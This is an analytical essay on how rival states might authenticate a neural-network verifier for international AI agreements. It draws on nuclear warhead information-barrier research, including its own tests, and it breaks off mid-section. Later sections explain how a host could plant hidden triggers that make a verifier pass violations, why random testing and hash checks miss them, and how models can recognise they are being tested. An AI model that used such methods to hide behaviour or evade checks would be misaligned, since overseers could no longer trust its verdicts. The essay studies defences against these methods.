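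A dishonest host could prepare tubes to match a fake. To prevent this, the host must present several prepared sets, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the reference and one to each of the other items. For ten objects including the reference, and a 10% chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, Philippe and colleagues calculate that a cheating host would escape detection at most 19% of the time. A second independent round would reduce that to about 4%. A cheating host also risks exposing real information, since a mismatch leaves a visible pattern in the tubes.

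The 2016 experiment used aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. It correctly found no significant difference for a matching arrangement, and it easily detected three altered ones. A fourth altered arrangement, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a P value of 0.013, meaning that a matching object would look at least that different about 1.3% of the time. If the two sides had agreed to reject only P values below 1%, this fake would have passed. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter test or repeated measurements for differences this small.

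Other groups have pursued the same goal. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* reports on a second 2016 method, by R. Scott Kemp and colleagues, which protects the data with a physical equivalent of a hash that needs no electronics or software. The most recent design, in Kowitt, Moore and colleagues' *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026, first titled *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*), combines a physical disguise with very simple circuits. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues criticize old computers because they still depend on stored software that someone must authenticate. Their circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each roughly a centimetre in size, which an inspector could X-ray or take apart.

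The method relies on each isotope absorbing neutrons strongly at particular energies. Slower neutrons take longer to cross the two metres to the detector, so arrival time indicates energy. The circuit blocks every pulse outside the agreed time windows, counts the rest, and displays the total in binary on a row of lights. Only 15 of its parts handle the raw signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam disguises the warhead's contribution to the count.

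In the main test, Kowitt and colleagues compared highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead part, with depleted uranium. They divided the count in a window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons by the count in one where it does not. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted, a difference of six standard errors, which is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The calculation uses only two days of measurements because the neutron source was too unstable on other days.

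They also acknowledge that they have not tested plutonium, or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They do not say how anyone would authenticate the detector, the high-voltage supply, the cables or the neutron generator, and they accept that someone could secretly install a doctored component. The converter in the IBX II presents a similar difficulty. Simplifying the part that computes the verdict does not help the inspector authenticate the equipment that supplies its input. Analog parts are also inflexible, since measuring a different isotope means physically adjusting the circuit.

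### Has any barrier satisfied both sides?

For Kütt and Glaser, an information barrier succeeds only if the host is willing to use it on classified items and the inspector has high confidence in the result. In 2019, after thirty years of research, they wrote that these criteria had "never been met simultaneously".

Glaser and colleagues know of one case in which American officials certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it. This may be the occasion Glaser described to Princeton Engineering, when Americans showed Russian inspectors a green light in the early 2000s. One of the Russians remarked that the light proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

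The position appears not to have changed since 2019. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* mentions field demonstrations in 2020 and 2022 but still calls authentication "an open problem in arms control". In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) largely avoid the problem. They propose tracking warheads with cryptographic records and sensors on handling equipment, and they class direct checks for a warhead's presence as optional and highly intrusive. In 2026 Kowitt and colleagues wrote that no state had yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. Talks on verifying warheads are still being rehearsed, as in the 25-person tabletop exercise described in VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026).

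Politics is also a reason for this record. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited missiles and bombers, so neither government had to accept a barrier, and the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. Even a good device may have had no treaty that called for it. But politics does not explain why researchers who control their own exercises have also left authentication unfinished. The UK and Norway only pretended to do it in 2009, and Kütt and Glaser left the X-ray check of their chip for later.

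Glaser presented the IBX II, which costs about $250, as a benchmark and invited others to build something simpler or defeat it. AI researchers who cite nuclear information barriers as a precedent should also treat it as a benchmark. It shows how much of a verifier two rivals might be able to check, but the nuclear field has not yet completed that check, even for a program of 4,000 bytes.

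## Checking the chips, the code and the weight file of a neural verifier

To authenticate the IBX II, an inspector has to check one old processor, a few newer parts and about 4,000 bytes of code. For a neural verifier, the inspector has four questions to answer:

1. Do the chips carry out their instructions correctly?
2. Does the code that runs the network do the agreed calculation?
3. Is the weight file the one both sides agreed to use?
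4. Do those weights make the network give correct verdicts, even on inputs that a cheating host has prepared?

Engineers have at least partial methods for checking the chips, the code and the identity of the weight file. Checking how the weights behave is a different kind of problem, and a framework from Sandia National Laboratories helps explain why. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz describes the development of treaty equipment as a chain from written requirements through design and construction to the working device. At each step, inspectors compare what the engineers have produced with the trusted result of the step before. They need to establish that the new result does everything the two sides agreed on and nothing else.

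Brotz distinguishes two ways to make the comparison. An exact comparison checks the product against a copy the inspector already trusts, and fails if a single bit differs. Without a trusted copy, the inspector needs a functional comparison, which means working out what the product does and checking that against the list of agreed functions. A product that passes can then serve as the reference for exact comparisons. For example, engineers might study a program's machine code at length once, and afterwards only confirm that the device contains the same bits.

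Exact comparison works on a weight file. The functional comparison that should come first is difficult because it has to match a billion numbers against a page of requirements. Brotz lists eight kinds of functional comparison that would be useful for ordinary software and electronics, such as checking source code against requirements or a finished circuit board against its layout. Many of the tools for this are still being researched or do not exist. He also warns that comparing a finished system directly with its requirements is harder and less certain than going step by step. An inspector of a circuit board can read the schematic and the layout along the way, but training produces the weights without any such intermediate document.

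### A billion parameters on a 1970s processor

A billion one-byte parameters take up 250,000 times as much memory as the IBX II's program. Someone reading one byte per second would finish the program in a little over an hour and the parameters in about 32 years.

An inspector might still hope to keep the simple processor and put up with slow verdicts. A language model handles text in word-pieces, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. For each word-piece, it typically uses every parameter in one multiplication. The 6502 has no instruction for multiplying, so a program has to build each product from shifts and additions. Suppose this takes 150 cycles, the basic time steps of the processor, which completes a million of them per second:

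1,000,000,000 × 150 ÷ 1,000,000 = 150,000 seconds

That is about 42 hours for one word-piece.

The timings of published 6502 routines for multiplying two one-byte numbers support the assumption. The routine in NESdev's *8-bit Multiply* takes about 153 cycles, and the one in Lysator's *6502 mul* about 130 on average. *Keldon's 119 cycle multiply with 16-bit output* saves some time by looking up partial results in tables, and mentions another routine that needs 38 cycles.

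| Cycles per multiplication | Hours per word-piece |
|---|---|
| 153 | 42.5 |
| 130 | 36 |
| 119 | 33 |
| 38 | 10.6 |

These figures leave out adding up the products and fetching the parameters. A 6502 can address only 65,536 bytes directly, so it would have to load the parameters in more than 15,000 parts for every word-piece.

Hobbyists have shown how much such overheads matter. *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, by adunk, describes a small language model on a 1980s home computer whose processor is a close relative of the 6502. The model takes about 60 seconds per word-piece, although the multiplications alone should take less than four. If the same ratio held for a billion parameters, one word-piece would take about four weeks. Memory also runs out quickly. Hackaday's *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* (2025) reports that a different model, with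 260,000 parameters, needed an extra 2 megabytes on the same type of computer.

Even at 42 hours per word-piece, a record of 1,000 word-pieces would take nearly five years. A government could divide the work among about 1,700 machines, which together could process one such record per day. At $250 each, the price of the IBX II, they would cost a little over $400,000. A government could afford this, but the inspector would then have to authenticate 1,700 computers, the connections between them and a large amount of modern memory. Even trusted processors would not solve the whole problem, because they would run a network with a hidden trigger just as accurately as one without.

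### Computers that check each other

The processors in AI data centres have billions of transistors, and nobody can reliably show that such a processor contains nothing unwanted. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the alteration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its design among the problems that still need research.

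Buying ordinary commercial chips does not avoid the problem. Brotz treats such equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, because that party could have altered it.

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make a complex chip that both sides can trust. His design instead repeats each computation on three clusters of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, so each side has to trust only its own chips. Nothing leaves unless all three clusters get the same result. The host cannot get a false pass by tampering with its own cluster, because the inspector's cluster would get a different result. The inspector's cluster handles the host's secrets but cannot send them out, because the host's cluster would not produce the same message.

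Both sides do have to trust the parts that direct the data, but these can be very simple. For instance, a fibre-optic splitter gives each side an identical copy of whatever passes through it. It can be two strands of glass fused together, which an engineer can inspect with a microscope.

A laser can also carry hidden information in its timing or in slight changes to its light. The host's equipment therefore converts each outgoing message into an electrical signal and back into light, and sends it on at a randomized time. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's cluster, which can check that the host has not altered the message.

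Disagreements can also leak information. The inspector's cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer as a signal, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum rate of faults. That limit would have to be very low, because Cankaya considers even a few bits potentially serious at this point in the system. If up to three faults were allowed in 300 checks, the cluster could choose among about 4.5 million patterns of faults, enough to convey 22 bits.

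Erasing the cluster between checks would at least prevent it from collecting secrets over time. Cankaya describes a way to prove that a computer has kept nothing in memory, which he proposes as an optional check on the host's own AI servers:

1. Fill the whole memory with random data that no program can compress.
2. Ask for randomly chosen pieces of that data, with a strict deadline for each answer.
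3. Treat late or wrong answers as a sign that the computer has used some of its memory for something else.

The deadline is meant to stop the computer from storing the random data elsewhere. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes at least 1,000. Wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their solid-state drives. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

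A government might not be able to make a processor fast enough to run a large model, even for its own use. Cankaya proposes letting a small, trusted computer supervise a fast, untrusted one. When checking a recorded computation, the small computer passes on the inputs but withholds the recorded output. The fast computer then has to do the calculation, because it does not have the output that its result must match.

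This works when the answer is a long list of numbers. It would be much less useful for a pass-or-fail verdict, because a sabotaged computer could answer "pass" every time. To detect this, the inspector could compare the network's intermediate numbers across several types of processor, or mix in test records that should fail.

Some of the components exist as research prototypes. One is TrustGuard, a small device that checks a processor's results before they leave the computer. Its designers built a version on a programmable chip using only 3,543 lines of hardware description. Another project, SAFER PATH, is meant to spread a program across processors of different makes, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip. The complete system is still a working draft. Cankaya asks, among other things, how to install and power the clusters and feed data into them without giving either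 side a way in. Baker and colleagues also list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things still to be built.

Recomputation depends on the clusters not sharing a flaw, so they come from different suppliers. But they must all load the same weight file to give the same output. If that file contains a hidden trigger, all three clusters will give the same false verdict.

### One side's hardware and the other side's program

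In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, Sandia engineers Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) propose a barrier based on a reconfigurable chip, an FPGA. They argue that the chip can have fewer unneeded functions than a microprocessor, and so offers an attacker less to exploit. The barrier could also work with many kinds of detector, so the two sides would not have to authenticate and certify entirely new hardware for each type of measurement.

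*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) then divides this barrier between the parties. The "red" side processes the secret measurements, and the "black" side receives only the non-secret result. The host supplies the red hardware, and the inspector supplies its firmware, the program or configuration it runs. Each party also brings its own black side, so neither has to read the result from the other's display. The host knows that the hardware near its secrets contains no transmitter, and the inspector knows what the firmware is supposed to calculate.

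The inspector still needs evidence that the host's chip is running that firmware. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* (2019) describes one possible method. Engineers add a small checking circuit to the chip's configuration. This circuit and an external device start from a shared key and each generate a sequence of numbers. The sequences match as long as the chip is running the approved configuration, and nobody has to read the configuration out. The method helps detect a swapped configuration, but it is less clear what it would show about a chip with sabotaged silicon.

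The host has the reverse problem, since it must certify firmware written by the other side. *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a joint report by Sandia and the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment, notes that one party usually starts with more confidence in a piece of equipment and the other has to catch up. Under separate provisioning, each side starts with more confidence in one half of the device. The 2024 version is still a design concept.

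The same division could be applied to a neural verifier by having the inspector alone train the network. The inspector would then have no reason to fear a trigger planted by the host, but the host would have to accept a billion parameters from its rival. The inspector could train the network to output "fail" whenever the host's model had some secret feature, and so learn about that feature from the verdict. It could also train the network to produce false accusations. The host might tolerate a small leak if there were few verdicts, but probably not accusations that it could not disprove. Letting the inspector supply the weights therefore turns an authentication problem into a certification problem, and solving either one requires knowing what the weights do.

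### Calculating on encrypted data

Another Sandia project tries to replace special hardware with cryptography. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple prototype that measures a mock warhead and stores only encrypted outputs. Inspectors can take these outputs away and analyse them later with a method that keeps the original data hidden.

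The method moves the complicated analysis to equipment the inspectors already trust. They still have to trust the detector and the step that encrypts its readings, because even perfect cryptography protects false measurements as well as true ones. Negus and colleagues say inspectors could use existing tools to gain confidence in both. Their prototype analysed a mock item whose secrets were only nominal.

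For neural networks, the most relevant cryptographic tool is a zero-knowledge proof of a calculation. The host would prove that the agreed weights, applied to data whose hash the inspector already holds, gave the verdict "pass". The inspector would not see the data or need to trust the host's chips. According to Cankaya, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on a single AI processor to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 word-pieces. At that speed, a processor could produce about 108 proofs a day. This is slow compared with running the model normally, but it may be fast enough for an inspector who samples a few hundred records.

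Cankaya nevertheless keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan, to adopt if they mature. Such a proof would show that the host used the agreed file and did the calculation correctly, but not whether the verdict was right.

### The code that runs the network

The code is the part of a neural verifier that most resembles a traditional information barrier. Running a trained network mainly means repeating a few operations, so the code does not need to grow with the number of parameters. The Commodore 64 model does its whole calculation in hand-written assembly language, and the program and its parameters fit together on a floppy disk. An inspector could check such a program with the methods the UK and Norway used, including a joint specification and two independently written versions.

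Commercial AI software is much larger, because it has to be fast. To repeat a calculation exactly, Cankaya would record the versions of several layers of software, including the processor maker's toolkit, the machine-learning library and any custom code for particular operations. Checking all of this line by line would be a huge job. Recomputation makes it less necessary, since the inspector can run the network with a slower, simpler program and compare the results. But this works only if the two programs are expected to give identical results, and AI programs often aren't.

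The reason is rounding. Most AI software uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI processors split long sums among many small circuits, and different processors and programs split them differently.

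The discrepancies are usually tiny, but one could turn a pass into a fail if the network's score is close to the threshold. They also make tampering harder to detect, because a host could blame a suspicious difference on rounding.

Cankaya solves this by recording everything that affects the order of the sums: the software versions, the type of processor, the exact weights, how the work is split among processors, and how many requests the computer handles together. Only the last changes during normal operation, so the extra record is small. With this information, another type of processor can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, although his program is not yet optimized for speed.

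He needs this method because his system has to check whatever calculations the host ran. The verifier is easier to check, since the two sides can choose its arithmetic in advance. If they specify whole numbers throughout and leave enough room for the largest possible sum, the order of addition does not matter, and two correct programs will give identical results.

The loss of accuracy may be small. Cankaya quotes figures for zkLLM, which works with whole numbers, showing that the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose only from 6.520 to 6.528. This suggests that the two sides could specify a large network precisely enough for each to write its own code and expect identical answers. They would still need to test the whole-number version of a verifier separately, because its hardest decisions might differ from the original's.

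### What a hash proves

Checking the identity of the weight file is the easiest of the four tasks. A computer can reduce a billion parameters to a 32-byte hash in seconds. If both sides record the hash when they agree on the file, either can later confirm that a copy is exact.

The host could attack this check by preparing two files with the same hash, one to show the inspector and one to use. For a sound 256-bit hash function, finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around ten trillion years on a computer that made a billion billion attempts per second.

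Rivals may not agree on which hash function is sound, since each may suspect that the other's national standard has a weakness the other knows about. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a warhead-tracking system that addresses this by combining a function from the SHA family, which the United States uses, with one from Russia's GOST family. The combination remains secure as long as either function does. The software is publicly available, and the same approach would work for a weight file.

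A host could compute the hash from the agreed file and then run a different one. In Cankaya's system, the inspector could avoid this by hashing the copy that its own cluster loads. The hash should cover the prompt, the threshold and the method of splitting text into word-pieces as well as the weights. These all belong in the agreed package because changing any of them, even a few words of the prompt, can alter a verdict.

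With these precautions, the inspector can be almost certain that the file in use is the agreed one. But a matching hash is no evidence that the agreed file is trustworthy. If the host planted a hidden trigger during training, before the two sides recorded the hash, every copy would have the correct hash and the trigger would still work. Sealing the computer afterwards would prevent later changes to the file but would not remove the trigger.

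Random selection does not help the inspector find a fault in the agreed weights either, because every copy has the same fault. It only catches a host who has altered some of the copies.

Random selection only works, according to MacArthur and colleagues, if the inspector can validate a component completely, given enough time and access. The inspector has no method for doing this with a large neural network, even though a weight file is in some ways ideal for random selection. An inspector can carry the file home on a memory stick and study it for years without asking the host for anything.

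Researchers found the weaknesses in the UK-Norway barrier's agreed design by examining the steps of its algorithm. A hash comparison cannot replace that examination for either a program or a neural network.

### A neural network for recognizing warheads

Lyu, Lyu and colleagues have already proposed a neural network as the verifier in a nuclear inspection. Their method, developed at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, is described in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge* (April 2025). They consider information barriers too complex and too dependent on electronics, which might contain hidden backdoors. They also want to avoid the template method, which requires a trusted reference warhead.

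The inspection would work as follows:

1. The host declares its nuclear material.
2. The two sides run computer simulations of possible measurements and use them to train a network together. They then seal the finished program.
3. They jointly prepare numbered sets of plastic rods and neutron detectors. The inspector chooses a set at random, and the host spot-checks that the numbers match.
4. The host uses the rods to build a wall in a random pattern of its own, which it keeps secret from the inspector.
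5. The inspector starts a neutron source, which causes some of the uranium in the item to split and release more neutrons. These pass through the wall to the detectors.
6. The inspector enters the detector counts into the network, which returns 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake.

Rods fill 60% of the wall's 400 holes. They deflect neutrons and scramble the image of the object, so the 1,024 detectors do not reveal its shape. The detectors are gel tubes like those Philippe and colleagues used.

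There are about 10¹¹⁵ ways to fill 240 of the 400 holes, and each produces a different set of counts. Nobody could list every reading a real warhead might give, so Lyu and colleagues train a network to generalize from examples. They generate the examples with a Monte Carlo simulation, which follows many randomly moving neutrons and counts how many reach each detector. Each example consists of the detector counts and a label, which is 1 if the object contains enough fissile material and 0 if not.

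The whole study took place in simulation. The paper includes images of simulated detector readings but does not give the network's accuracy, size or number of training examples. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, mentions "millions" of virtual components and "extremely high accuracy", but neither claim appears in the paper. The article also says that the developers still have to convince China's military leaders that the system would not leak secrets, and persuade other countries to adopt it.

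The network's output should depend only on the amount and quality of the material, not on the warhead's design. Lyu and colleagues test this with loose pieces of uranium of the same total mass and enrichment, which count as real warheads in the test. This helps to protect the design, but it also means that an object can pass without being a warhead. A host could present loose material and keep the weapon, although it would have to give up a weapon's worth of uranium to do so. In practice, the method is an attribute test, although it borrows its language from zero-knowledge proofs.

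It is also unclear how much the network contributes. In the paper's examples, objects with less or poorer material produce visibly fewer neutrons, and Lyu and colleagues say that the signal strength stays consistent if the share of filled holes does not change. Adding up the 1,024 counts and comparing the total with a threshold might therefore work nearly as well as the network. An inspector could check that rule on paper, but Lyu and colleagues do not compare it with the network.

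The two sides check the trained network only by running it on a test set, a separate collection of simulated examples. If the error rate is low enough, they accept the network; otherwise they adjust the settings and train it again. This is a reasonable way to look for ordinary mistakes, but it would not find a hidden trigger unless one of the test examples happened to contain it.

Joint training provides some protection because the inspector can examine the simulations and labels before they are used. The two sides could also retrain the network from the same examples on separate computers and compare hashes of the resulting weights, provided they fix the random starting values and the order of the arithmetic. A match would show that the weights came from the agreed data and code. The paper does not propose this check, and the check would not reveal a trigger that one side had hidden in the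 data.

The wall makes such a trigger easier to use. The host chooses the pattern of rods, and the pattern affects the counts the network receives. A host that had planted a trigger could therefore activate it by arranging the rods in a particular way, without changing the object. The inspector could not object to the arrangement, because the procedure requires the host to keep it secret.

Lyu and colleagues rely on repetition to make cheating unlikely. They illustrate this with a well-known puzzle about a tunnel with a locked door, in which someone without the password has a one-in-two chance of being caught in each round. After 16 rounds, the chance of escaping is 1 in 65,536. That calculation works because the checker makes a new random choice each round that the cheat cannot predict. In the warhead scheme, the same network evaluates every round and the host chooses the wall, so a host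 with a working trigger could use it in all 16.

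## Whether testing can reveal a dishonest verifier

Lyu and colleagues accept their warhead network once it makes few enough mistakes on simulated test examples. An inspector could test a billion-parameter verifier the same way, by giving it records of clear compliance and clear violations and comparing each verdict with the known answer. The inspector can do this at home, and nobody has to understand the weights.

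### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the verifier gives the wrong verdict on a fraction p of all inputs. The chance that it gets through n randomly chosen tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without an error, the inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A few errors would raise that bound, but the reasoning would be the same.

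Such tests work well against crude sabotage. If a host had trained the verifier to pass 1% of all violations, 300 tests on violating records would have a 95% chance of exposing it, as with random checks on workloads. To avoid detection, a cheating host would therefore have to train the verifier to pass a much narrower set of violations.

The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. The real records are secret, so the inspector has to build tests from other material, such as public code or invented cases, which may differ from what the host's data centre produces. The bound is also an average over many inputs, while a cheating host needs a false verdict only on inputs it has prepared.

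Suppose the hidden trigger is one particular string of 64 bits, or eight bytes. In a vocabulary of 65,536 word-pieces, that is a sequence of four. The verifier works correctly unless this string appears at an agreed place in the record, in which case it always answers "pass". There are 2⁶⁴ possible strings, or about 18 quintillion, so random tests are very unlikely to include the right one:

| Tests without an error | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance that any test contained the trigger |
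|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 18 quadrillion |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 1 in 18 trillion |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 1 in 18 billion |

A million random tests would have about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of hitting the trigger. An inspector who ran a million tests every second would need about 400,000 years to have an even chance of hitting it. The statistical bound would still be correct, because the failure rate on random inputs is tiny, but the verifier would fail on every record that the host wants to get through.

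Real triggers are often less exact. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single word-piece is enough. If any one of the four word-pieces in its proper place were enough, a million random tests would activate the backdoor about 60 times. But an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses by including them in the training data with normal answers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai did this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) when they built four tampered models to test a detector.

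Even without a planted trigger, a capable model may behave differently in a test, because such models often recognize that they are being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that the evaluation group Apollo Research doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports more generally that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

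### Comparing a device with an untampered copy

Fuzz testing, a technique from the 1980s, feeds a program random inputs, including abnormal ones, to see whether it crashes. The differential version gives two systems the same inputs and compares their outputs, so nobody needs to know the correct answers. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* applies this to a radiation detector that the inspector owns but has to hand over to the host for certification. The procedure is:

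1. The inspector measures a known source many times with randomly chosen settings, and keeps both the settings and the results secret.
2. The host takes the detector away to certify it, and may tamper with it.
3. Both sides use it on the warhead.
4. The inspector gets it back, repeats the same measurements with the same settings, and compares the two sets of results.

To allow for the randomness of radioactive decay, the researchers used a rule much like the IBX II's. It compares the counts p and p′ in each of the detector's 1,024 energy channels:

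χ²/ν = (1/1024) × Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

The denominator accounts for random variation in both measurements. The result is about 1 if the two spectra differ only by chance, and larger if something else has changed.

The researchers then tampered with their own detector in two ways. Both times they left the analysis program unchanged and altered a common software library it uses, so a hash of the program would have shown nothing wrong.

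The first alteration took effect only between 2 and 3 pm, the agreed time of the inspection. It duplicated 10% of the recorded gamma rays, which would let a host remove a tenth of the material from a warhead. The inspector's random settings included the computer's clock, which they set to times between 1 and 4 pm, so about a third of the tests fell within the active hour. Of 100 repeated measurements, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, while none did on the untampered detector.

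The other alteration added or removed counts to bring the total close to the value expected from a real warhead. Unusual detector settings changed the total, which triggered the false correction, and 70 of 100 measurements raised the alarm. The researchers had to raise the threshold to 4 for this test, probably because the detector's response had drifted with its surroundings. Even at that threshold, the untampered detector set off one false alarm.

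The method found both alterations because their triggers were broad. If the malicious code had been active for only one second in a year, 100 random clock settings spread over that year would have had about a 3-in-a-million chance of hitting it. The researchers also describe an alteration that their tests would have missed: code that activates only when the spectrum shows plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, which would never happen in tests with a caesium source. Testing with standard samples of plutonium and uranium would help, but these are much harder to bring to an inspection. The researchers cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests, as a historical parallel.

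They expect the method to be less useful for information barriers, which release only one to six bits and have few settings to vary. A 10% change is easy to see across 1,024 channels, but it changes a pass-or-fail verdict only for an item near the threshold. This problem is smaller for a neural verifier, because the inspector can run it at home and read its full numerical output. If the verifier computes in whole numbers, two honest copies will agree exactly, so a single difference would be evidence of tampering.

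But the method needs a reference system that the inspector trusts. The detector has one because the inspector owned it and recorded its behaviour before the host touched it. A jointly trained network has no earlier, untampered version, because the host took part in the training that produced its weights. Comparing copies of the file therefore cannot reveal a trigger planted during training.

The inspector could train a second network alone and use that as the reference. But two separately trained networks will disagree on some records even if neither has been tampered with. If each independently gives a wrong verdict on 2% of records, they will disagree on about 39 records in 1,000. The inspector would have to investigate all of these, and would learn nothing about the trigger unless one of the records contained it.

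### How far the undetectability theorem reaches

Even cleverly chosen tests can miss a dishonest verifier. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it hidden behaviour that no efficient test will detect.

If the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers, the theorem applies to any classifier, and no efficient method will find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original. If the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models that rely on randomly drawn weights, namely random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

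The theorem means that no general-purpose test can guarantee that a classifier is honest from its answers alone. It does not settle whether someone could hide a trigger in a billion-parameter verifier from every efficient examination, because an inspector who holds the weight file can examine more than the answers. It also does not show that the triggers people actually plant are this well hidden.

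The result for simple models also shows a risk in joint training, because the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training program and tampers only with the random numbers. If the host chose the random starting weights, the host and inspector could therefore inspect every training example and still end up with a hidden trigger.

One remedy Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest is to generate the random numbers with a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple version, each side picks a long random number and sends the other its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and add them. Neither side can steer the total, because the hashes prevent each from changing its number after seeing the other's. The two sides would also need proof that the training ran as agreed. The researchers warn that this is much harder if the untrusted party contributes expertise as well as computing power, as a host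 would in a joint project.

### Checking one input at a time

An inspector may not need to know whether the network contains a trigger. It would be enough to know whether the record now under examination activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an honest function and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
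2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but changes at most a small fraction ε of all answers.
4. The defender receives either the altered function with its trigger or the honest function with an ordinary input, and has to say which.

The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a random sample of inputs and learns a new function from them. The sample will probably contain none of the altered answers, so nothing in it would lead the new function to reproduce a false answer. If the two functions disagree about the input under examination, that input is suspicious. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

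A rare trigger defeats random testing, but here it therefore hurts the attacker. With unlimited computing power, the defence works reliably as long as ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For a class with a VC dimension of a trillion, a trigger that appears in one input in 2⁶⁴ would easily be rare enough.

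Christiano and colleagues show that the defence still works with realistic computing power for any class whose functions a fast algorithm can learn from examples. Small decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even faster check when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the questions the tree asked about the input, since an unusually long path suggests a special exception. But for general circuits of reasonable size, they prove that no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Large neural networks are so flexible that an inspector cannot count on them belonging to a class with an efficient defence.

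The rules also require the attack to work for a trigger chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide it too easily. A host planting a trigger in a verifier would choose it, and could make it unlike any ordinary record. A newly trained network might then disagree with the old one about the trigger simply because neither was trained on anything similar.

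*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. In a jointly trained verifier, this would be a host who supplied some examples marked "pass" that should be marked "fail", but had no control over the random numbers or the finished weights. Kaneko proves that such an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is fundamentally harder to reconstruct than to install. If the training process can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same process and learn it too.

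Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. When the secret was the position of a key in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. When the secret was a cryptographic problem too hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

This result is encouraging for joint training, because it gives the two sides a reason to restrict what each can contribute. But the defender needs examples of the trigger at work. Kaneko assumes these are available and notes that red teams or investigators of past incidents may supply them. An inspector who has never seen the trigger has no such examples. The result also does not cover an attacker who controls the training randomness, edits the weights directly, or designs training inputs around a secret key.

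### Removing a trigger without finding it

Someone might be able to disarm a trigger without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

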